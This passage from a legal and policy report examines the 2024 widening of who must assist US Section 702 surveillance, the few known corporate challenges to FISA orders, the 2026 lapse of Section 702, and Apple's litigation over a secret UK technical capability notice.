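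That bill did not become law, but Congress passed a revised version of the definition as section 25 of the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* of 20 April 2024. Goitein (2026), a surveillance law specialist at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to the Senate that supporters of the new definition revealed its text three days before the House voted on it. The revision left parts (A) to (D) unchanged and, according to the Congressional Research Service, expanded the term ECSP to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications.

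The new part removed both obstacles the government had met under part (D). The business no longer has to provide a communication service or have access to communications. Any service will do, and access to equipment is enough. The words "may be used" extend the category to equipment that is not carrying or storing any messages at the time.

The new part excludes any entity that "serves primarily as" a public accommodation facility, a dwelling, a community facility or a food service establishment. Congress added these exclusions after criticism of the December draft. It also added the word "custodian" to the final part of the definition, which now covers "an officer, employee, custodian, or agent" of any listed provider, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. Zwillinger and Lane thought "custodian" could include outside firms that supply a provider with equipment, storage or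 even cleaning.

### A data centre, an office landlord and a hotel

The change is clearest for colocation data centres. Under the old definition, an operator had a good argument that it gave nobody the ability to communicate and could not get into its customers' machines. The new definition covers the operator because it provides a service, its staff have physical access to servers that store communications, and none of the exclusions applies. If the unnamed company did run a colocation business, the amendment covers it.

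The new part very likely covers the owner of an office building too. Running a building normally includes services such as maintenance and security, and the owner can enter the rooms where tenants' cables meet the outside network. The exclusion for dwellings protects only residential landlords. Neither the statute nor any published decision defines "service" narrowly, though an owner might still argue that letting space is not one.

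ZwillGen gives an example of how the government might use the wider definition. A large American company rents offices at One Vanderbilt, a Manhattan tower with its wiring already installed. One of the company's directors is a foreigner living abroad, so the government may target him. It has the landlord open the communications room and routes the company's traffic through secret equipment that picks out the director's messages. Instead of the landlord, it could approach the company's security contractor or the firm that shreds its paper. The example uses "upstream" collection, in which the NSA takes messages from the network as they pass, instead of asking an email company for a particular account. Zwillinger and Lane wrote the example about the December draft, but the four exclusions in the final Act do not cover an office tower.

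The new part excludes hotels because they are public accommodation facilities, but the exclusion applies only to that part. A hotel that runs its own wifi for guests may already be an ECSP under part (B), for the reason a court gave in the cruise line case. Its lawyers could not safely rely on the 2024 exclusion to resist a directive about that network. They would have a better argument if the directive concerned a guest's own equipment.

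### The dispute over the new wording

Critics objected mainly to the number of businesses the government could now compel. Goitein listed grocery stores, barber shops, fitness centres and places of worship, which all provide a service and have telephones and computers. She also pointed to the landlords of the commercial buildings where tens of millions of Americans work.

Her second objection is that a business such as a landlord or a gym usually has no way to separate one person's messages from everyone else's. An email company that receives a directive can find one account and hand over its contents, but a landlord or a gym might have to give NSA staff direct access to its equipment, and so to all the traffic, including messages between Americans. The agency would then be trusted to keep only the messages of legitimate targets. This seems the more serious objection, because it would apply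 even if the government approached very few businesses.

The government argued that changes in technology since 2008 had left a gap in the law. Garland (2024) wrote to the Senate's leaders on 18 April, two days before the Act became law, and enclosed a longer letter from Assistant Attorney General Carlos Uriarte. They called the change technical and narrowly tailored. Uriarte wrote that the government still could not target Americans or anyone inside the United States, even indirectly by targeting a foreigner as a pretext.

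That is true, but Zwillinger and Lane had already agreed that the government could not use the wider definition to target Americans. They were concerned about Americans who write to a target or use the same network, and about the businesses that would have to help. The Hill's *DOJ courts Senate on warrantless spy bill ahead of looming deadline* quotes lawmakers replying that the department had not denied how far the provision expanded the law.

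Uriarte committed the Justice Department to applying the new definition "exclusively" to the type of provider in the court case, and he described the number of such companies as "extremely small". The department would name them to Congress in a classified appendix and report every six months on its use of the definition. He said the drafters had not named the type of service because doing so could alert foreign adversaries to a sensitive method of collection.

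Twenty-five organisations disputed the need for secrecy in a joint letter of May 2024, published by the Brennan Center (2024), and asked the government to declassify the type of provider so that Congress could write "data centres" into the statute instead of a phrase that covers most businesses. The New York Times had already reported that the case was about data centres, and Warner had all but confirmed it in public, so any foreign target who was going to change his behaviour because of that information could already have done so. Their argument seems right, because secrecy by then protected little and was the main reason for the vague wording.

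They also pointed out that one administration's promise does not bind the next. Goitein made the same point to the Senate in January 2026, a year into a new administration. Only the committees that receive the department's classified reports can check whether it has kept the commitment.

### What a similar company could argue now

The unnamed company won because the statute's wording did not cover its service. This is an attractive argument for a company, which can make it without proving that anyone's rights were violated or seeing the government's secret procedures. But a legislature can remove the argument with a single amendment, as Congress did less than eight months after the public learned of the ruling. Congress had similarly changed the law in 2018 during Microsoft's dispute over emails stored in Ireland. It could not have overturned a constitutional ruling so easily, but Yahoo's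 case shows how hard it is for a company to win one.

A data centre that received a directive today could still argue that it has "access to equipment" only if it can log in, because Congress knowingly reused a word that the Court of Review had read in its computing sense in 2023. The argument is respectable but would probably fail. Access to a machine, unlike access to a message, naturally includes being able to touch it. Congress also changed the definition in response to the 2023 decision, and this reading would restore that decision's result.

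The government's promise would not help much either. A letter from the Justice Department does not amend a statute, and a company outside the promised category could not easily get a judge to enforce it. A statement of what Congress intended would be more useful. In *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement*, Warner (2024) recorded his committee's understanding that the government would use the definition only for the type of service in the court case. But he placed the statement in the Congressional Record on 2 May, twelve days after the Act became law. Judges usually give little weight to explanations legislators offer after voting, and even less when the text is clear.

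The new definition adds many businesses that are legally entitled to contest a directive, but few are likely to do so. Yahoo and the unnamed company had specialist lawyers with security clearances, whereas an office landlord or a cleaning contractor probably would not know how to find such a lawyer. A large data centre operator is better placed to contest a directive and may also have a commercial reason to do so. Zwillinger and Lane warned that American colocation companies could lose customers to foreign competitors that cannot receive directives.

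### Attempts to narrow the definition

Warner admitted during the Senate debate that the provision "could have been drafted better". Changing it then would have sent the bill back to the House and delayed the renewal of Section 702 past its deadline. Instead, he promised to narrow the definition in a later bill, which his explanatory statement identified as the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The Senate passed the Section 702 bill unchanged.

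His committee did limit the new category in its version of that act. The government could use it only for a provider of "the type of service at issue" in the 2022 and 2023 opinions, according to the text reproduced in *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified*, by the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth. Since the service is kept secret in those opinions, a business could not have told from the law whether it was covered. The bill partly solved this by requiring a directive to include a summary of the service. Restore the Fourth still objected that the public would not know whom the law could compel.

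The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version without such a limit, according to The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel*. The annual defence act that Congress eventually passed also lacked one, according to news reports linked from Restore the Fourth's page, so the definition stayed as broad as it was when Warner made his promise.

Members of Congress tried again in 2026, when Section 702 was due for renewal. Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (S. 3893) on 23 February. It would have removed the 2024 category and the word "custodian" on 31 December 2026. Until then, it would have restricted directives in the same way as Warner's text, and required officials to consider declassifying the type of service within 180 days.

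S. 3893 would also have made the FISA Court less dependent on companies' objections. The Attorney General would have had to send it each new directive under the 2024 category within seven days of serving it, with a description of the company and the service. Before collection began, the court would also have received a summary of the equipment and the kind of access involved. It could then have reviewed the directive without waiting for a petition, but only to decide whether the service was of the permitted type. For a business that would never hire a lawyer to fight a secret order, this review would probably have been a more reliable protection than the right to petition.

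None of the temporary limits would have restored the unnamed company's victory. They confined the new category to the type of service in its case, so its service was the most certain to remain covered. Only repeal would have restored the ruling. S. 3893 provided for repeal at the end of the year, and S. 4082 proposed it directly. In the House, *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (Biggs, 2026) combined an expiry date for the definition with a limit on directives. Congress enacted none of these proposals before Section 702 lapsed in June.

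In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the section. *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reported that Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, and that the remaining dispute was about that plan and whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. The definition of a provider was no longer a main issue, and a simple renewal would presumably bring back the 2024 wording unchanged.

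## How rarely companies object: phone records and the expiry of Section 702

Companies are publicly known to have contested surveillance required by FISA, or by the temporary Protect America Act, at least four times. Two of these challenges were Yahoo's refusal and the 2022 petition, and the other two came in 2014.

| Began | Company | Demand | How the company objected | Main ground | Result | When the public learned of it |
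|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Yahoo | Protect America Act directives | Refused | Customers' Fourth Amendment rights | Lost, August 2008 | January 2009 (name in June 2013) |
| January 2014 | Verizon | Order for phone records in bulk | Petitioned while complying | Customers' Fourth Amendment rights | Lost, March 2014 | April 2014 |
| Late 2014 | Unnamed | Section 702 directives | Refused | Too little protection for Americans' messages | Lost, late 2014 | June 2017 |
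| 2022 | Unnamed | Section 702 directive | Petitioned | Service outside the legal definition | Won, 2022 and on appeal in 2023 | August 2023 |

The three challenges based on customers' privacy failed, and the only successful one was about a definition.

Four challenges is very few for surveillance on this scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Because companies contest directives, not the individual targets the government later names under them, the number of challenges is better compared with the number of companies that receive directives. The government does not publish a list of those companies. If only ten had received directives in each of the 18 years from 2008 to 2025, they would have had 180 opportunities to object under Section 702,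 and they are known to have objected twice.

The true number of challenges could be higher. The public learned of the late 2014 refusal about two and a half years later, and only through lawsuits by civil liberties groups. Other cases may still be secret. A company's lawyers may also persuade officials to narrow or drop a demand before it reaches court, which would leave no judgment to declassify.

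### Seven years of phone records

The clearest example of companies not objecting is the bulk collection of phone records. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI ask the FISA Court to order a business to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government used it to obtain the records of nearly all the calls that certain carriers handled, including calls within the United States.

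Each order ran for about 90 days and required the carrier to send the NSA its new records every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said or the customer's name and address. The NSA kept them for five years. Analysts were allowed to search them only for a number they had reasonable grounds to link to particular terrorist groups.

In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013), dated 29 August, Judge Claire Eagan explained why she thought the bulk collection of phone records was lawful. The Supreme Court had held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they reveal those numbers to the phone company. The government also had to show that the records were relevant to an investigation. It argued that some of them were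 records of terrorists' calls, and that nobody could find those without collecting all the records. Eagan accepted that this made all the records relevant.

She acknowledged that this was a low standard. She thought other parts of the law made up for it, including limits on how the NSA used the records and "an available mechanism for an adversarial challenge in this Court by the record holder". But she noted that no recipient of a Section 215 order, including the carriers ordered to hand over bulk phone records, had ever challenged one.

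The government had first applied for the bulk records in May 2006, so carriers had complied for more than seven years. Eagan was treating a procedure that nobody had used as a safeguard. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Clapper* six months earlier, citing providers' right to object as one reason other people did not need to be able to sue. A company's right to object can therefore help the government defend a programme in court even if no company uses it.

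### Verizon's petition

The first challenge to a Section 215 order came on 22 January 2014. The government removed the company's name from the papers, but the Benton Institute's *Surveillance court rejected Verizon challenge to NSA calls program* identifies it as Verizon.

By then the programme was no longer secret. Edward Snowden had leaked one of Verizon's orders in June 2013, and customers had sued the government. In December 2013 Judge Richard Leon, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled in *Klayman v. Obama* that the collection was probably unconstitutional. He ordered the government to stop collecting the plaintiffs' records, but suspended his order while the government appealed.

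Verizon received its next production order on 3 January 2014. It asked the FISA Court to "vacate, modify, or reaffirm" the order in light of Leon's ruling, and promised to keep complying in the meantime. The company did not argue that the order went beyond what Section 215 allowed. A commentator on the blog emptywheel (2014) described the petition as less a challenge than a question about whether the FISA Court had considered Leon's opinion.

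That description seems fair, but Verizon had some reason to ask, because it had not seen the court's reasoning. The FISA Court's main order of 3 January stated that the judge had considered Leon's opinion, but the government apparently did not give Verizon that order until the company had filed its petition. A carrier normally received only a shorter order specifying what to produce.

Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the petition on 20 March in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2014). She first held that Verizon could raise its customers' rights, relying on the Court of Review's decision in Yahoo's earlier, unsuccessful challenge.

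Collyer then considered Leon's reasons for not following *Smith*. The police in that case had recorded one suspect's calls for 13 days, whereas the NSA was building a five-year database covering millions of people. Leon thought carriers had in effect entered a joint intelligence operation with the government. He also thought modern technology made the records far more revealing than in 1979, because people use phones so much more.

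She replied that most of this concerned what the government might do with the records once it had them. Under *Smith*, a customer who gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on, whatever the customer expected. This reading is faithful to *Smith*, but it gives the size of the programme almost no weight. Her order came eight days before the production order was due to expire anyway.

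Verizon had conceded that Section 215 authorised bulk collection, which turned out to be the programme's weakest point. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the section did not authorise it, and Congress voted to end bulk collection the following month. The successful plaintiff, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), was a Verizon customer, and Snowden's leak allowed it to show that the government had collected its records. In this case the leak did more to bring the programme under effective review than the carriers' right to object.

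### The refusal of late 2014

Later in 2014, another company went further than Verizon and refused to obey Section 702 directives. The ACLU called it the first publicly known refusal. The government asked the FISA Court to compel the company to comply, and the case again went to Judge Collyer.

The government has blacked out most of the details of what it wanted from the company. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2014), Collyer described the directives as an "expansion" of Section 702 collection. The emptywheel blog post *Did NSA Start Using Section 702 to Collect from VPNs in 2014?* (2017) speculated that the company ran a virtual private network, a service that passes customers' internet traffic through its own servers.

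The company argued that the government's procedures did not work for its service because the NSA was unusually likely to pick the wrong account and would regularly collect Americans' messages from its servers. It also objected that the procedures did not require the government to delete those messages immediately.

Collyer was not convinced that such mistakes would happen often, and she thought the NSA's later checks would catch any that did. Analysts had to keep reviewing what they collected, stop collecting if the target proved to be an American or inside the United States, and normally destroy the messages. But the NSA's director could decide in writing to keep a particular message, for example because it contained significant foreign intelligence. The emptywheel post notes that Collyer seems to have reached her view without asking the NSA how often it had made such mistakes before. The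 company could not supply that figure itself. Yahoo had the same difficulty in 2008.

It also asked to read two secret opinions that the government was quoting against it. Its lawyer had a Top Secret clearance, but Collyer refused, and she explained why in a separate opinion (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2014). She had checked that the government's quotations were fair, and thought it was mainly for the executive branch to decide who needed to see classified material. She added that the law's 30-day deadline for deciding the case, which is meant to give companies a quick answer, was too short for the government to redact the opinions and for the company to respond to them.

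### The protection Congress gave telephone companies

Companies have had less reason to worry about lawsuits since 2008. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised surveillance without court orders, and telephone companies helped carry it out. When newspapers revealed this, customers filed dozens of lawsuits against AT&T, Verizon and other carriers. Yahoo had these suits in mind when it asked for a court order in 2007.

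Congress stopped the suits in the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which also created Section 702. Under the Act, a judge must dismiss a lawsuit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies, for example, that the company was obeying a FISA Court order or a directive, or that it never gave the alleged help.

Another ground applied retrospectively to companies that had helped with the President's anti-terrorism surveillance between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, if officials had told them in writing that the President had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but not whether the surveillance itself had been legal. A federal judge in California dismissed the suits against the carriers in 2009, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2011.

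This protection went beyond the ordinary immunity for obeying an order, because it covered companies that had helped without one. It applied only if the Attorney General was willing to issue a certification, which carriers that had cooperated could expect. A carrier that had insisted on a court order gained nothing from its caution. Companies probably learned from this that they took little financial risk by going along with the government.

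Section 215 separately protected companies that produced records in good faith under an order. The carriers in the phone-records programme therefore did not rely on the retrospective immunity and faced little risk of a successful lawsuit throughout.

### The threats of 2024

Companies might be less willing to help with surveillance when the law behind it is expiring, because they could doubt whether they are still required to help and still legally protected if they do. Section 702 nearly expired in April 2024, before Congress renewed it for two years. Senator Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee at the time, later said that a couple of major companies had threatened to stop participating, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction in Congress*.

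He did not name them, and he supported renewal, so he had reason to stress the danger of a lapse. He explained the threat by saying that companies did not mind helping "as long as they get indemnification", meaning protection from lawsuits. If he was right, the companies were mainly worried about their own liability. Congress renewed the law before anyone could find out whether they would carry out the threat.

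### The lapse of June 2026

The two-year renewal ran out in April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions, the second until 12 June. Negotiations collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with little intelligence experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who had supported Section 702 refused to extend it if he was going to hold the post, and it lapsed for the first time since it was enacted in 2008.

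The lapse changed much less for companies than the word suggests. Congress had written a transition rule into the 2008 Act, and the Congressional Research Service explains its effect:

- Existing directives remain in force until their own expiry dates.
- Companies keep their protection from lawsuits when they obey those directives.
- A company can still challenge a directive in the FISA Court.
- The government can still ask that court to compel a company, and the court can hold it in contempt if it disobeys.

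The FISA Court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection under them could continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). The court had also ruled in Yahoo's case that it could enforce directives after the law behind them expired. Congress later clarified the transition rule.

Some lawmakers still feared that companies would stop helping. Warner called continued cooperation after the deadline "a high-risk proposition". Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, also warned that companies might refuse. NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* reported a concern that litigation could interrupt the flow of intelligence for an unpredictable length of time. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, did not think the risk was great but considered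 it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily have removed.

The Brennan Center replied that companies had "zero incentive" to stop complying, because they could not be sued successfully for complying, and stopping would defy settled law and risk fines of $250,000 a day or more. Goitein told NPR that the FISA Court would probably resolve a challenge in less than the 30 days allowed.

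The Brennan Center was right about the law, but it overstated how quickly a company would be punished. The $250,000 figure comes from the government's motion against Yahoo, and a company can be fined only after it disobeys a judge's order. A company could therefore refuse, wait for the judge to rule, and then comply, paying only its legal fees. The lawmakers had some reason to worry about a gap of several weeks, but not about a long one.

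Companies may also have been less sure of their protection than the Brennan Center assumed. Malay Mail (2026) reported that Goitein and her colleague Hannah James themselves recognised that telecommunications companies might be reluctant without a clear renewal. The law firm Wiley, which advises providers on such orders, went further in *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), referring to a "lack of such protections" for companies responding to FISA directives. This conflicts with the statute's liability protection, but a company whose lawyers had given it similar advice might still have hesitated.

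The transition rule was less clear about whether agencies could add new targets under certifications approved before the lapse, and Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* noted this uncertainty. A company could perhaps have complied for existing targets but refused to help with new ones. It would have had a better argument than Yahoo's claim that the court had lost its power altogether, but it probably would still have lost, because a directive normally covers targets that the government names later.

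As of early December 2026, no company is publicly known to have refused or sued because of the lapse. That is weak evidence that none did, because a sealed petition filed in the summer could have been argued and decided by then without anyone outside the court and the government hearing of it, as happened in 2014.

### Why companies comply

Fines cannot explain why so few companies file petitions, because a company that complies while it petitions, as Verizon did, does not risk a fine. The threat of fines matters later, once a company has lost before a judge and must decide whether to keep refusing. Yahoo, for example, began surveillance on the day it received the order denying its request for a stay.

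Immunity probably explains more, because it removes the main financial reason to ask a court whether an order is lawful. Yahoo cited its own legal exposure when it refused in 2007, and Warner gave a similar reason for the threats of 2024. The 2026 lapse did not test this explanation, because the transition rule preserved both the companies' immunity and their duty to help. Companies would be expected to keep complying under that rule whether they cared about immunity, fines or neither.

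The phone-records programme offers some evidence on whether secrecy deters challenges. Carriers had complied for seven years without a challenge, and Verizon filed its petition seven months after the leak. Their legal duty to comply and their protection from lawsuits had not changed in between. Once the programme was public, customers could ask Verizon what it was doing to protect them. But Judge Leon's ruling had also given Verizon a new legal argument, and the company based its petition entirely on that ruling. The publicity may have mattered mostly because it let customers sue and obtain the ruling.

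Companies may also comply because they think the surveillance is lawful or useful, or because their lawyers expect a challenge to fail. That expectation was reasonable after the decision against Yahoo. The public record does not show which of these reasons led companies to comply, because it contains almost nothing about companies that considered objecting to an order and decided not to.

### Where renewal stands

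Section 702 was still lapsed in early December 2026, and its supporters wanted Congress to renew it before the members elected in November took their seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was among those who wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long opposed the programme in its current form, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

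The public had still not seen the FISA Court's opinion of March 2026, on which the continuing surveillance depends. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release on 24 November, saying the court had found "major compliance problems".

If Congress does not act before the certifications expire in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate FISA Court order for each target. Companies will then have no Section 702 directives to obey, and the section will no longer protect them if they hand over new messages without other legal authority.

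## Apple and the United Kingdom's secret notices

British ministers can issue a technical capability notice (TCN), which requires a company to be able to read its customers' data even before any agency asks for a particular message. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one aimed at its encrypted storage service. Apple stopped offering the service's strongest encryption to new British users and has since brought two claims against the Home Secretary. The US government also pressed British ministers to back down. As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether the notice is lawful.

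### How the Home Secretary gives a notice

The rules are in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, mostly in Part 9, *Miscellaneous and general provisions*. A notice makes sure that a company will be able to carry out a warrant or similar authorisation to obtain someone's data. The police or an intelligence agency still need that warrant or authorisation because, as two lawyers at University College London, Keenan and Basri (2026), explain in *The Ticker Tape*, a notice does not itself authorise surveillance.

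A Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, can give a notice to a postal or telecommunications company. Telecommunications companies include those that store communications for their customers, so the power covers Apple's iCloud and probably many cloud operators. The minister must consider the notice necessary to ensure that the company can give the help a warrant might require, and the steps it imposes proportionate to that aim. A notice can impose only the kinds of obligation listed in regulations, but these may include removing encryption that the company has applied. The minister can give a notice to a company abroad and require work to be done abroad.

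Before issuing a notice, the minister must consult the company and weigh the likely benefits against the number of users affected, the cost and the technical feasibility. If the notice would require the company to remove encryption, the minister must specifically consider the feasibility and cost of doing so.

A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must then approve the decision. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, but applies the standards of judicial review, under which the test is whether the minister decided lawfully and rationally. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide instead. A judge reviews every notice in advance, whereas no American judge reviews a Section 702 directive unless the provider resists it. But the Act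 gives the company no right to address the commissioner at this stage.

The company must obey the notice and needs the minister's permission to reveal that it exists. If the company disobeys, the government can ask a court for an injunction. It can do this against a company outside the United Kingdom only if the notice relates to interception or to communications data, which is information about messages other than their content. A notice lasts two years unless the minister renews it or adds to it, and a commissioner must approve either step.

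### Asking for a review

A company that objects to a notice can refer all or part of it back to the Secretary of State. The minister must consult the Technical Advisory Board, which considers the technical demands and the cost to the company, and a Judicial Commissioner, who considers whether the notice is proportionate. Both must let the company present evidence, and both report their conclusions to the company and the minister. The minister then revokes the notice, or changes or confirms it with the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

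The *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025) regulations allow 180 days for the whole review. Within that period, the minister normally has 30 days after receiving the last report to decide. The review can run longer only if the company, the minister and a commissioner all agree.

During the review, the company doesn't have to comply with the part of the notice it has disputed. This is an advantage over the American procedure, in which a directive stays in force after the provider files a petition. The weakness is that the minister who gave the notice also decides the outcome, although a commissioner can block a decision to keep the notice. A company that is still dissatisfied can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers, but the notice rules do not suspend the duty to comply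 while a claim is pending.

### The amendments of 2024

Parliament changed these rules in April 2024. The Home Office's response to a public consultation, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2025), says the aim was to prepare for multinational companies introducing technology that blocks lawful access to data.

One amendment bars a company from changing the services concerned during a review in any way that would make it less able to help with a warrant. A company that had developed stronger encryption but not yet launched it would have to wait. The restriction does not stop a company from withdrawing encryption, because that makes more data available to the authorities.

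Another amendment created notification notices, which let the minister order a company that has already given assistance under the Act to report planned changes "a reasonable time" before making them. The minister must consult the company first and consider whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. But the notice is secret, no Judicial Commissioner has to approve it, and the company cannot refer it for review.

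The 2025 regulations apply this duty to changes that would materially affect a company's ability to help, such as keeping data for a shorter time, losing the ability to supply the content of messages, or closing a service. They exempt companies that serve no more than 10,000 people and do not plan to serve more. They also exempt repairs to faulty software that leave its intended functions unchanged.

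A notification notice gives the minister time to prepare a technical capability notice before a change takes place, though it does not let the minister forbid the change. If the company then asked for a review, it would have to leave the product as it was, so the two amendments together could delay a new security feature by six months or more.

The Home Office consulted on the details for 12 weeks from October 2024 and received 19 responses, including two from technology companies and three from trade associations. It did not publish who made which comment. Several respondents objected that "relevant change" and "reasonable time" were poorly defined, which could leave companies uncertain or give the rules too wide a reach. The Home Office replied that it had deliberately kept the terms broad because companies differ so much, and that each company could discuss what the government expected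 when officials consulted it. Some also wanted to amend the Act itself, but the department said that codes and regulations could not contradict the Act.

The objection that the terms are vague seems justified. Under the Home Office's answer, a company must learn its obligations in private talks with the department that enforces them, and no judge has to approve the result. The exemption for repairs covers routine security fixes but would not cover a new encryption feature, because that changes what the software is meant to do.

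### The order to Apple and the withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection

The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The setting keeps the encryption keys on users' devices instead of Apple's servers, so Apple cannot read the stored data even if it receives a lawful request, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

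On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served a notice on Apple in January, requiring a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) summarises the article. The article predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in the United Kingdom rather than break its security promises to users, but said this would not satisfy the demand for access to accounts in other countries.

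Apple withdrew the setting later that month. New users in the United Kingdom could no longer turn it on, and existing users would have a period to turn it off themselves, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The setting stayed available everywhere else. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* notes that Apple had previously said it would withdraw services from the British market rather than obey orders to weaken them.

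### The attempt to keep the case secret

Apple also brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. On 28 February the Home Secretary asked the tribunal to keep secret even "the bare details of the case", meaning its existence, its subject and the identities of the parties. The judges agreed temporarily, so that her lawyers could argue for secrecy without revealing those details. The judges planned to publish only the case number, their own names and the fact that a hearing would take place.

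On 5 March the Home Secretary asked the judges to leave out even that. They refused, calling a hearing held entirely in secret "a truly extraordinary step". After the notice of the hearing appeared, the BBC, nine other media organisations and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty wrote to argue for openness. The two campaign groups also filed their own claim on 13 March, together with two individuals, Ian Hosein and Ben Wizner. The judges held the hearing in private on 14 March, because admitting outsiders would have revealed what the Home Secretary wanted to hide.

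The tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose information in a way that harms national security. Lord Justice Singh and Mr Justice Johnson considered themselves bound to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless it was irrational or she had made another legal error in reaching it. Applying this deferential standard, they still ruled against her on 7 April and refused to keep the bare details of the case secret, although they gave their full reasons only in a private judgment. The public could now know that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to issue notices, but the judges expressly did not indicate whether Apple had received one.

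Five members of the US Congress had also written to the tribunal, asking for permission to discuss the reported notice with Apple. The judges said they could not grant it and that the request should go to the Home Secretary. If Apple had a notice, it needed a British minister's permission to discuss it with legislators in its own country.

### Assumed facts

Nobody in court could admit that the notice existed, which made it difficult to hold a public trial. So on 23 July 2025 the tribunal ordered the government to agree on "assumed facts" with Apple. The judges would hear the legal arguments in public as if those facts were true, at a seven-day hearing in early 2026.

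Keenan and Basri describe how the tribunal had used this method in cases that followed Edward Snowden's leaks. It decided questions of law in public on assumed facts, then applied its conclusions to the real facts in a closed hearing without the claimants. The method works well for interpreting statutes but less well for judging proportionality, which depends on details such as how many people the notice affects and how the company would have to change its product. In *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*, Privacy International welcomed an open hearing but complained that the parties had to keep up "the fiction that the order does not exist".

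The same order refused WhatsApp's application to intervene in both Apple's case and the campaign groups' case. WhatsApp, which Privacy International called the world's largest provider of end-to-end encrypted services, had a clear interest in how the Act was interpreted. Its own product could be next, but after the refusal it had to rely on Apple's arguments or wait until it received a notice itself.

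### American pressure and the second notice

The American objections had begun within weeks of the first press report. On 25 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that forcing any company to build a "backdoor" into Americans' encrypted data would violate their privacy and create a weakness that hostile actors could exploit. Two days later President Trump met the British Prime Minister. He then told The Spectator, "We told them you can't do this," and compared the demand to something you hear about with China.

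By July British officials were telling the Financial Times that the government wanted a way out of the dispute. One said the matter annoyed the US Vice President and that the Home Office would basically have to back down, according to a later judgment by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026). On 19 August Gabbard announced that the United Kingdom had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data.

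On 1 October, however, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, covering only "British users". British officials told the newspaper that the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. Privacy International points out that nobody outside the case knows whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

That month the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the notice, or changed it substantially, under American pressure. The case ended without a ruling on whether the notice was lawful (Figueiredo, 2026, *Apple revives UK encryption fight with second legal challenge*).

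The campaign groups' claim continued. They asked to see the terms of any revised notice, but the tribunal refused because neither Apple nor the Home Office had publicly confirmed or denied that one existed, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The groups filed an amended complaint in February 2026 and had a hearing scheduled for that December.

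### The second claim

Apple brought a new claim in July 2026. The public learned of it on 4 August, when Liberty (2026) announced that the tribunal had told the campaign groups about the claim. Liberty also said the tribunal would hold a hearing in September to decide how to manage the cases together.

At the hearing on 17 September, the parties agreed that a December trial was no longer practical, and they expected one in the first half of 2027. They mainly disagreed about whether the tribunal could confirm that Apple had received a notice and reveal its contents.

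The judges heard one part of the argument in public, another without the campaign groups, and a third without either the groups or Apple. When the judges sat in private, the tribunal's own counsel, Jason Beer, argued for the interests of those who were absent, help that Yahoo did not have in 2008.

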